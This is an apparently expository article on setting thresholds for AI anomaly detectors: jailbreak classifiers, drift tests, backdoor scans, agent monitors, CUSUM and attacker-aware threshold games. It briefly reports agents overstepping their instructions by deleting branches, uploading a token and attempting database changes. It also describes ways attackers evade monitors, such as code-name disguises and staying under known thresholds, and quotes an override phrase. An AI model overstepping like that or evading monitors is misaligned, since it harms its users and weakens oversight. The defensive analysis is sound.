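# Sensitivity versus stability in anomaly detection for deployed AI

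## What a detector gives up when its threshold moves

Anomaly detection for deployed AI means watching a running system for signs that someone has attacked it, altered it or fed it data it cannot handle. A chatbot's operator may screen incoming messages for attempts to bypass its safety training. A bank may check whether this month's loan applications still resemble the ones its model learned from. In each case, a detector assigns a suspicion score to what it examines (an input, an output, an action or a whole model) and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

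A detector with a low threshold catches more attacks, but it also fires on benign change, meaning differences from the reference that nobody needs to stop, such as a new group of users or a software update. Raising the threshold makes the detector more stable, so it tends to stay silent through benign change, but it also misses more attacks. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, calls this the stability–sensitivity trade-off.

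### One detector and its errors

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a small classifier that scores a message between 0 and 1. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was built to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside text such as a web page. In Meta's example, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a message that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. Any threshold between those two numbers sorts them correctly. Messages that score in the middle, perhaps a security student's question about how such attacks are usually worded, are harder to sort.

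Suppose an operator runs a detector of this kind on 100 known attacks and 10,000 messages known to be harmless. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless messages flagged | Sensitivity | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 300 | 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 80% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 60% | 40% | 0.05% |

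Sensitivity is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Each threshold has its own miss rate and false positive rate, and this pair is called an operating point. In practice, operators often choose a threshold by looking only at the false positive rate on a calibration set of ordinary cases. For example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of several jailbreak classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

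These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the alarm unit, the item for which one alarm is counted and handled, which may be a message, an action, a session, a day or a model. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and Meta advises splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each, so a long harmless document has several chances to set off an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by defining false alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a harmless task a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

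Researchers often summarise all possible rows of such a table in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the attack's score and S⁻ is the harmless one's. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The formula contains no threshold, which is a serious gap for an operator who can tolerate disturbing only one harmless user in a thousand and so cares only about the highest scores. Gao tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instruction. The AUROC was 0.922. At the threshold fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm limit, the monitor caught none of the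 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. Gao had required 40 such cases for a firm result, so the zero is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of sensitivity.

### Four uses

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. Drift detectors compare recent data with a reference sample, usually from training. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats this as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. One common version takes a single feature, such as customers' ages, and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Tampering, meaning data that someone has corrupted or crafted to mislead the model, can look just like a new customer base or a changed data pipeline. Rabanser and colleagues note that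 distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. To tell which shifts are harmful, an operator needs correct answers for the new data, which are rarely available. The paper also does not claim to defend against a worst-case attacker, because most of its methods first compress each input to a few numbers, and an input can change without changing those numbers.

A jailbreak classifier compares a message, or a whole conversation, with a learned boundary between permitted and forbidden help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemical-weapons agents. Here the tampering is a prompt that extracts the forbidden help, and the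 harmless look-alike is an honest question from a chemist or student that uses the same vocabulary.

Some detectors check the model itself for a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes two main ways to scan for them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, ideally by comparing them with a set of reference models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. "Natural trojans" complicate both methods. These are shortcuts that a model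 learns without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit them just like a planted trigger.

A customer who reaches a model only through a paid service cannot inspect its parameters, and has to compare the service's answers with those of the model the provider claims to run. A dishonest provider may substitute a cheaper model, but an honest one can also change the answers by switching off the reasoning mode or adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's own). In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some authorised changes of this sort shifted a coding agent's behaviour further than three real alterations of the model did.

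An agent is a model that acts through tools such as mail clients, payment services and file systems. Its runtime monitor compares each action, or the record of a session, with what the user asked for. Some dangerous actions result from instructions that outsiders plant in text the agent reads. Others result from the agent's own overreach. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database. Often the only difference between a dangerous action and a benign one is permission, since developers do sometimes want branches deleted. Such monitors now run at scale. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a classifier that evaluates each action is the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding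 agent.

### Ten attacks in a million exchanges

In all four uses attacks are usually rare, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a million exchanges with a chatbot are attacks, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 9 of the attacks and about 500 of the other 999,990 exchanges. Its precision, the share of alarms that are attacks, is therefore about 9 in 509, or under 2%.

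The general formula, with base rate π (how common attacks are among everything examined), sensitivity s and false positive rate f, is:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Even with perfect sensitivity, only 10 of 510 alarms would be real, which is under 2%. For half the alarms to be real at 90% sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about nine in a million, some 55 times lower. Yet 0.05% is already a good figure. Cunningham and colleagues' newest system flagged that share of traffic during a month of shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic without acting on it.

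The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and in a fuller 2000 article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day. At ten records per event, that makes 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and about 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, around 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the performance of such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises intrusions.

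He said his figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, and operators of AI systems seldom know their base rate either. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests raising the rate by checking only high-value decisions, where attacks concentrate. Low precision is easier to tolerate when responding to each alarm causes little disruption. Five hundred extra confirmation calls before large bank transfers may be worth making, but locking five hundred accounts probably isn't worth it.

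Published test results can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in deployment, because attacks often make up a large share of the test set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless but suspicious-looking sessions varied that precision from 0.039 to 0.117, so the false positive rate depends partly on which harmless traffic the detector monitors.

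### Moving the threshold, or improving the score

Moving a detector's threshold doesn't change the scores it assigns. Where the scores of attacks and harmless cases overlap, a threshold that flags fewer harmless cases also misses more attacks. The overlap can be so large that no threshold is useful. When Lu and colleagues widened the tolerance of a model test just enough to pass every authorised configuration, the test caught none of the three altered models.

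A detector that scores inputs better can catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, hipocap's copy of Meta's card on Hugging Face, compares two generations of the detector at a 1% false positive rate on a private benchmark built from data outside the training sets. The older one caught 21.2% of attacks, and its same-sized successor caught 97.5%. The card attributes the improvement to a new training objective that reliably gives known kinds of attack the highest scores. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998.

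Giving a classifier more context can also reduce both missed attacks and wrongful refusals, which moving its threshold alone cannot do. Attackers had learned to make Claude write about dangerous chemicals under code names such as "food flavorings", which look innocent to a classifier that reads only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on prompt and answer with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt. Serious successful attacks fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, though this comparison rests on only 13 attacks under the old system and 2 under the new one. Refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. The change required 50% more computation.

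The usual way to ease this tradeoff is to add a second stage. In a cascade, a cheap and sensitive first detector passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate one. Cunningham and colleagues' final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and flagged 0.05%. If the first stage had refused everything it found suspicious, it would have refused roughly one exchange in eighteen. Because it only escalates, its threshold can be low. The first stage still limits what the whole system can catch, since an attack it misses never reaches the second stage.

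Adding a stage does not guarantee an improvement, though. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed security alerts before any analyst saw them. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 that showed it a real attack. The share of attack cases still visible to analysts dropped from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.37. By Axelsson's standard, a new operating point is an improvement only if it beats a random mix of existing ones. Closing 90% of all alerts at random would have closed about 90% of the real ones too, so the model did far better than chance, but the operator still missed more attacks in exchange for fewer false alerts.

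### What an adaptive attacker changes

When attackers adapt, a detector's false positive rate is easier to predict than its sensitivity. Ordinary users do not study the detector, so last month's false positive rate is a fair guide to next month's as long as the harmless traffic stays similar. Adaptive attackers learn about the detector and change their attacks, so past attacks no longer represent future ones, and a measured sensitivity of 90% applies only to the attacks in the test. An attacker who can find out where the threshold lies will naturally try to stay just under it.

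Axelsson already saw a mild form of this in a US military evaluation of intrusion detectors, where detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise to match, which he suspected was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. Evasion can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguising techniques on a set of hard science questions and saw the model's accuracy fall from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They worried about this difference because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less. Tests of agent monitors rarely include adaptive attackers, who appeared in only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

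### Which evidence answers which question

If their assumptions hold, proofs can show how many harmless cases an operator needs to support a promised false positive rate, and how much a low rate delays detection. Mathematical models address where to set the threshold when an attacker knows it and will respond. Simulations are useful for studying drift because the experimenter knows whether a change took place.

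Blind tests of backdoor scanners keep developers from tuning to the answers. Experiments on model services test whether a customer can tell a swapped model from an honest reconfiguration. Red-team exercises, in which people try to break a safeguard, give the most direct evidence of how attackers adapt, but they count only the attacks that people found. Held-out tests of agent monitors measure performance on tools, tasks or attacks absent from training.

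Researchers can get a believable false positive rate from live use because the harmless traffic is real, but they can seldom measure sensitivity because nobody has a list of the attacks that went unnoticed. Case reports describe how a false alarm affected a person, but not how often that happens. Experiments on the people who answer alarms test whether anyone acts on a correct alarm that arrives among five hundred wrong ones.

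## Proofs about false alarms, delay and sample size

A better score can reduce missed attacks and false alarms together, but only up to a limit. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved what that limit is in the simplest case, where a single observation comes from one of two known sources.

### The best score for one observation

Let f₀(x) be the probability of seeing x under harmless use, and f₁(x) its probability under attack. The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is how many times more probable x is under attack. Among all rules with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest sensitivity raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) restates.

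Flagging x adds f₀(x) to the false positive rate and f₁(x) to sensitivity, so the best rule flags the cases with the highest ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) until it reaches the allowed false positive rate. Let c be the ratio at which it reaches that limit. Any other rule with the same false positive rate must drop some cases with ratios above c and add cases with ratios below c. Both groups contribute the same amount, w, to the false positive rate. The switch therefore loses at least cw of sensitivity and gains at most cw.

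The lemma assumes that both distributions are known, and nobody can write down the distribution of jailbreak messages. Trained classifiers partly solve this problem. They are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) relies on an earlier result that the score minimising cross-entropy is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A real classifier only approximates that score, and only for the kinds of attack in its training data.

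Even the best possible score can miss most attacks. Suppose harmless observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean by 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, the optimal rule flags everything above 2.33 and catches 3.4% of attacks. If the operator can average 100 independent observations from the same source, sensitivity at that false positive rate rises to 99.6%. But collecting 100 observations takes time, and an operator rarely knows which observation to start from.

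### Adding up evidence over time

E. S. Page's 1954 rule, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), deals with the unknown starting time. It takes the log-likelihood ratio of each observation, ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), and keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0

The rule raises an alarm when W reaches a level h. On harmless data ℓ is negative on average, so W keeps returning to zero. On attack data the average of ℓ is positive and equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far the attack distribution lies from the harmless one. Once an attack starts, W climbs by about D per observation, so it takes roughly h/D observations to reach h.

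In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a lower bound on CUSUM's average time to a false alarm. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) go through his argument in *Beyond boundaries*. If a single sum starts at a fixed moment and never resets, the probability that it ever reaches the threshold h on harmless data is at most e⁻ʰ. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new sum at every observation and stopping when any of them reaches h. Lorden proved that if a new test starts at every observation, and each has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until the first false alarm from any of them is at least 1/α observations. For CUSUM, α = e⁻ʰ, so the average is at least eʰ observations.

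He also proved that if any detector averages at least γ observations before a false alarm, its worst-case average delay cannot be much below log(γ)/D when γ is large. The worst case combines the least favourable starting time with the least favourable data before it. CUSUM reaches this limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits George Moustakides with showing in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, for small γ as well as large.

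For the shift of half a standard deviation, ℓ(x) = 0.5x − 0.125 and D = 0.5²/2 = 0.125. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 observations sets h = log(10,000) = 9.21 and waits about 9.21/0.125 = 74 observations to detect the change. For one false alarm per million, h is 13.82 and the delay is about 111.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | D | Delay at one false alarm per 10,000 | Delay at one per million |
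|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 111 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 295 | 442 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 2,763 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by only 50%, while halving the size of the change quadruples the delay. A monitor that can accumulate evidence can therefore meet a strict false-alarm limit with relatively little added delay, but it is slow to detect small changes.

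These are approximations. The eʰ figure is a guaranteed minimum, and according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), finding the exact relation between h and performance requires solving intractable integral equations. The delay formula is accurate only for high alarm levels. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated stream whose mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. With h = 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the shift, while h/D predicts 400. With h = 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. They note that 60 observations are two months for a daily measurement but one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second.

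Itkin applied the theory to language models, treating the first token of a hallucination (a passage the model makes up) as the moment of change. With D estimated at 3.5 and one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, Lorden's limit is log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

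Itkin attributes much of the gap to the score. When a detector adds up a score other than the true log-likelihood ratio, a smaller information rate replaces D in the delay formula. For the learned score this rate was D/4.5, so the formula predicts a delay 4.5 times the minimum. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because the loss comes from its shape. The 1.3-token limit is rather uncertain, because the estimate of D assumes the data follow a bell curve, which Itkin elsewhere says is wrong for these features.

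### What happens when a test is repeated

Many monitors do something simpler than CUSUM and run an ordinary statistical test every day or week. Suppose each check of harmless data has a probability p of raising a false alarm. It stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

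If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten (the figure Gao calculated), 64% after twenty and 92% after fifty. To keep the total at 5% over ten checks, the operator has to set the false-alarm rate of each check to about 0.5%. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) use this calculation to criticise an earlier drift detector by two of them, which repeated a test on sliding windows of 40 batches.

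Sliding windows overlap, so their results are not independent and the formula for independent checks is no longer exact. Gao gives bounds that hold under any dependence. If each of n checks has a probability p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is between p and np. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the problem to 1940, when William Feller noticed that researchers on extrasensory perception were collecting data until their results became significant. Francis Anscombe later called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that a fixed-sample test repeated on a deployed model's endless stream of data will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model stays perfectly stable. In a comparison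 in *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams without drift.

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm too. Its guarantee covers only the average wait, so a false alarm can come early even when the average is 10,000 observations. For a detector that runs independent checks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the compounding formula gives a 63% chance of at least one in the first 10,000 checks. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes a minimum average wait from a limit on the chance of a false alarm by a fixed date, and both from a limit on the chance of one ever happening. Ackerman and colleagues' correction raises the critical value as data accumulate, so that the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, stays at α. The average wait is then 1/α, which is only 20 steps at α = 5%.

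### Guarantees that hold at every look

Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. Ramdas and colleagues explain them in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets against the claim that the data are harmless. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. When the expected wealth stays at 1, statisticians call the wealth a test martingale.

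Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 1/α. Expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 1/α, multiplied by 1/α, is at most 1, which means the probability is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939, and it gives an alarm rule. An operator who will accept a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20, or 100 if the accepted chance is 1%. If both distributions are known, the wealth that grows fastest under attack is the product of the likelihood ratios. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same ratios.

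An e-process extends the idea to a set of harmless distributions. The gambler bets against every distribution in the set and counts only the smallest winnings, so the evidence is strong only when none of them fits the data well. A confidence sequence gives a range for a quantity such as an error rate after every observation, and with probability 1 − α all the ranges contain the true value. The operator can raise an alarm as soon as the whole range lies beyond an acceptable limit.

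Limiting false alarms delays detection. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) with D = 0.05 and a 1% limit on false alarms, detection takes about log(100)/0.05, or 92 observations. If the classifier drifts in a direction that nobody anticipated, the evidence stops accumulating.

That calculation assumes the betting starts at the moment of the change. A gambler who has been betting on an attack through a long harmless period will have lost almost everything. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by 0.125 per harmless observation on average and rises by 0.125 per attack observation. After 1,000 harmless observations, the gambler needs about 1,000 attack observations to recover the original stake. CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, but each reset creates a new opportunity for a false alarm.

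A compromise is to start a new bet at every observation and divide α among the bets. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* notes that the shares must add up to no more than α, so they eventually become tiny and late bets need very strong evidence. Suppose α is 5% and the bet that starts at observation s gets a share of α/(s(s + 1)). The half-standard-deviation shift then takes about 30 observations to detect if it comes at the start, 171 if it comes after 10,000 harmless observations and 245 after a million. For late changes, these delays are longer than CUSUM's, but they may be tolerable where a false alarm would shut down a service.

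Detection is harder when the operator has to learn from the stream itself what harmless data look like. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) analyses a detector that raises an alarm when its latest confidence interval for a quantity such as the average no longer overlaps an earlier one. After T harmless observations, another d from an attack move the running average by only about d/T of the true shift, while the uncertainty is around 1/√T. The delay therefore grows roughly with √T, so a change after a million observations takes about ten times as long to detect as one after 10,000. Shekhar and Ramdas prefer a second detector that also computes intervals backwards from the newest data. It reacts faster, but it guarantees only that the average wait before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α).

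A software tutorial, glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, shows how avoiding false alarms can delay detection in a simulated support chatbot whose hallucination rate should stay below 30%. Each week an automated judge scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. With the true rate steady at 28%, computing a fresh confidence interval every week produced false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the anytime-valid monitor produced none. In a second run, the rate began to climb after week 15, and the monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The tutorial shows only one run of each kind. Its monitor was set to allow a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have taken longer to detect the rise.

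A detector can also keep the weaker guarantee, on the average wait before a false alarm, without most assumptions about the data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up e-processes that start at successive times and raise an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. The average wait is then at least 1/α for every distribution in the harmless set, even if the observations depend on one another. They apply this to the Cleveland Cavaliers' margins of victory and defeat. They count as harmless any pattern of results with an average margin of −1 or worse, and otherwise assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points. With the average wait set to at least 1,000 games, the detector picked up the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

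### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

All of this assumes that the harmless distribution, or a set that contains it, is known. An operator with a classifier usually has only a calibration set of harmless cases from which to choose a threshold. Of the scores in that set, the highest gives the fewest false alarms when used as the threshold, with an alarm for anything above it. How many cases does the operator need to trust that the true false positive rate is at most α?

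Picture the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases would exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if every calibration case happened to fall below that score. For m independent cases, the probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. If the operator will accept a probability δ of being wrong, then (1 − α)ᵐ must be at most δ, and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

Certifying a 5% false positive rate with 95% confidence (α and δ both 0.05) takes 59 harmless cases. This follows from the same compounding formula as before, since 59 independent checks at 5% have just over a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A 1% limit takes 299 cases and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the rate gives a good approximation. The earlier chatbot example needed a false positive rate of about nine in a million for half its alarms to be real, and certifying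 that rate would take about 333,000 harmless cases.

These are minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold at the highest harmless score may miss most attacks. More data allow a lower threshold. With 93 cases, the operator can use the second-highest score and keep the 5% limit and 95% confidence. With fewer than 59, no threshold within the range of the data guarantees that limit at that confidence, and Gao's audit of agent monitors sets none in such cases.

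The sample size also depends on what counts as a case. Three thousand messages from thirty users are closer to thirty cases than to three thousand if each user has a recognisable way of writing. Gao makes the same point about repeated attempts at one task, and adds that the guarantee covers the average over all harmless traffic, not each group of users separately. The false alarm rate could therefore be 0.1% overall but much higher among chemists.

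### Where deployed systems break the assumptions

The classical results require the harmless distribution to be known and stable. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of one distribution before a change and another after it "extremely oversimplified", and gives the example of a sensor that drifts while working normally. Even newer methods need a trustworthy baseline. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes a monitor for compromised servers that leak a model's parameters. Its proof requires the monitor to be calibrated while the server is known to be clean, then used with the same kinds of prompts, model, hardware and serving software. A routine upgrade breaks those conditions. If the server was already compromised during calibration, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

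One response is to allow for more kinds of harmless change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α under every process that a permitted model allows. If an attack also fits the permitted model, the monitor's chance of ever raising an alarm on it is therefore at most α too. Each benign change that an operator adds to the permitted set may make some attacks harder to detect.

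Regularly updating the reference data is another way to cope with harmless drift, and it carries a similar risk. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that once the reference and recent data both come from after the change, there is no difference to detect. A detector that keeps no earlier evidence may then miss the change permanently.

Observations in ordinary traffic are not independent, since one user may send twenty similar messages or a news story may prompt thousands of people to ask the same question. Standard CUSUM counts each repeat as new evidence. If every observation arrived in ten identical copies, the sum would climb ten times as fast, and an alarm level of 9.21 would act like one of 0.92. The guaranteed average wait would fall from 10,000 observations to two or three distinct ones. Test martingales and e-processes can handle dependence, but the odds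 for each bet must be fair given all earlier observations, and those odds are hard to work out for human conversation.

The false-alarm guarantees still hold against an attacker who responds to the detector, because they concern only harmless data. Shin and colleagues' guarantee on the average wait before a false alarm holds even if an adversary watches the stream and chooses when and how to change it. Their results on delay typically also assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it.

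The formula h/D also treats the attack distribution as fixed, but an attacker would choose one close to the harmless distribution. Reducing the shift from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.05 cuts D by a factor of 100. At one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the delay grows from 74 observations to about 7,400, even for a CUSUM rule designed for the smaller shift. In either case, an attack that needs only twenty observations will usually be over before the alarm.

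## Models of an attacker who knows the threshold

An attacker who stays close to harmless behaviour usually has to settle for doing less damage. How close the attack must stay depends on the threshold, so an operator who sets a threshold also influences which attack arrives. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One side, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best reply. For an operator who leads by choosing threshold t, the problem is to minimise

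loss(t) = cost of false alarms at t + damage from the attacker's best reply to t

Sensitivity to a fixed set of past attacks appears nowhere in this formula.

### Working out the best reply

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack of strength a has normal scores with mean a and the same standard deviation. It does a units of damage if its score stays below the threshold, and none otherwise. The chance of staying below is Φ(t − a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expected damage is

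aΦ(t − a)

A stronger attack does more damage when it escapes detection but escapes less often, so the attacker picks the strength that maximizes the damage per escape multiplied by the escape rate. The last column shows what an operator would expect after testing only attacks of strength 4.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Best strength | Chance of escape | Expected damage | Expected damage if strength is always 4 |
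|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.67 | 63% | 1.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.34 | 75% | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 3.09 | 82% | 2.53 | 2.00 |

In the fixed test, which uses attacks of strength 4, a detector with threshold 2 catches 98% of the attacks, and the expected damage is 0.09. An attacker who knows the threshold would instead use strength 1.67 and do more than eleven times as much expected damage. The gap is small at threshold 4 only because strength 4 is fairly close to the attacker's best choice there. Lowering the threshold still helps against the adaptive attacker, mostly by forcing a weaker attack.

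To choose among the three thresholds, the operator must also decide how much loss to assign to a false alarm. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless cases for every attack, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 0.01 units. The total losses at thresholds 2, 3 and 4 are then 3.33, 1.88 and 2.53, so threshold 3 is best. If damage counted ten times as much relative to a false alarm, threshold 2 would be best, and if it counted a tenth as much, threshold 4 would be. The false positive rates at thresholds 2 and 4 differ by a factor of about 700.

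The example also assumes that attackers lose nothing when the detector catches them. If an attacker loses 2 units when caught, the best attack strength at threshold 3 falls from 2.34 to 1.91, and the expected damage falls from 1.74 to 1.65.

### Spam filters and adapting spammers

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues measured this effect on email. Their filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message. The spammer knew the filter completely and could add innocent words to a message. Each added word subtracted one unit from the spammer's payoff, and each delivered spam added 20. For each message, an algorithm found the fewest words that would get it past the filter, and the spammer added them if there were fewer than 20.

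One test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter was tested at three thresholds, set by treating a blocked legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a delivered spam message. Before the spammer adapted, the filter missed 94, 124 and 165 spam messages, respectively. Afterwards it missed all 481 at all three thresholds.

Dalvi and colleagues then adapted the filter to the spammer's strategy. For each incoming message, the filter identified the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised to look exactly like it, and added their probabilities to the evidence for spam. Misses fell to 93, 123 and 164, and the filter blocked no legitimate mail, but the spammer was still adapting to the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter began to treat words used as camouflage as evidence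 of spam, spammers dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as evidence.

### Putting a price on damage

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, let the operator move first. Their detector watches a water network for falsified pressure readings, and a higher threshold means a longer wait before the alarm, as with CUSUM. The attacker knows the threshold, chooses when to start, and continues until the alarm. The operator's loss is

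L = C · FP(η) · T + D(k) summed from k = kₐ to kₐ + δ(η)

Here η is the threshold, FP(η) its false positive rate, C the cost of a false alarm and T the number of time steps. D(k) is the damage an undetected attack does at step k, kₐ is the step at which the attack starts and δ(η) is the detection delay. For each possible delay, an algorithm finds the start time at which an attack would do the most damage, then picks the delay with the lowest total loss.

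In the example, damage follows the demand for water over 24 hours. With C = 7, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after five hours. The attacker starts at hour 10 and does 91 units of damage, out of a total loss of 171.3. The other 80.3 units come from false alarms, which implies a false positive rate of about 48% per hourly check. Few operators would tolerate that rate, but the model chooses the threshold only by the losses it assigns to damage and false alarms. With C = 8, the best threshold takes six hours to detect an attack.

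Ghafouri and colleagues also allowed the threshold to change during the day, with a penalty of 10 units per change. With C = 8, the best schedule was sensitive around peak demand and very tolerant in the morning, and cut the loss from 181.86 to 138.88. When the penalty was 45 units or more, a single threshold was best. The same reasoning would justify a stricter monitor while an AI agent can move money than while it can only read files.

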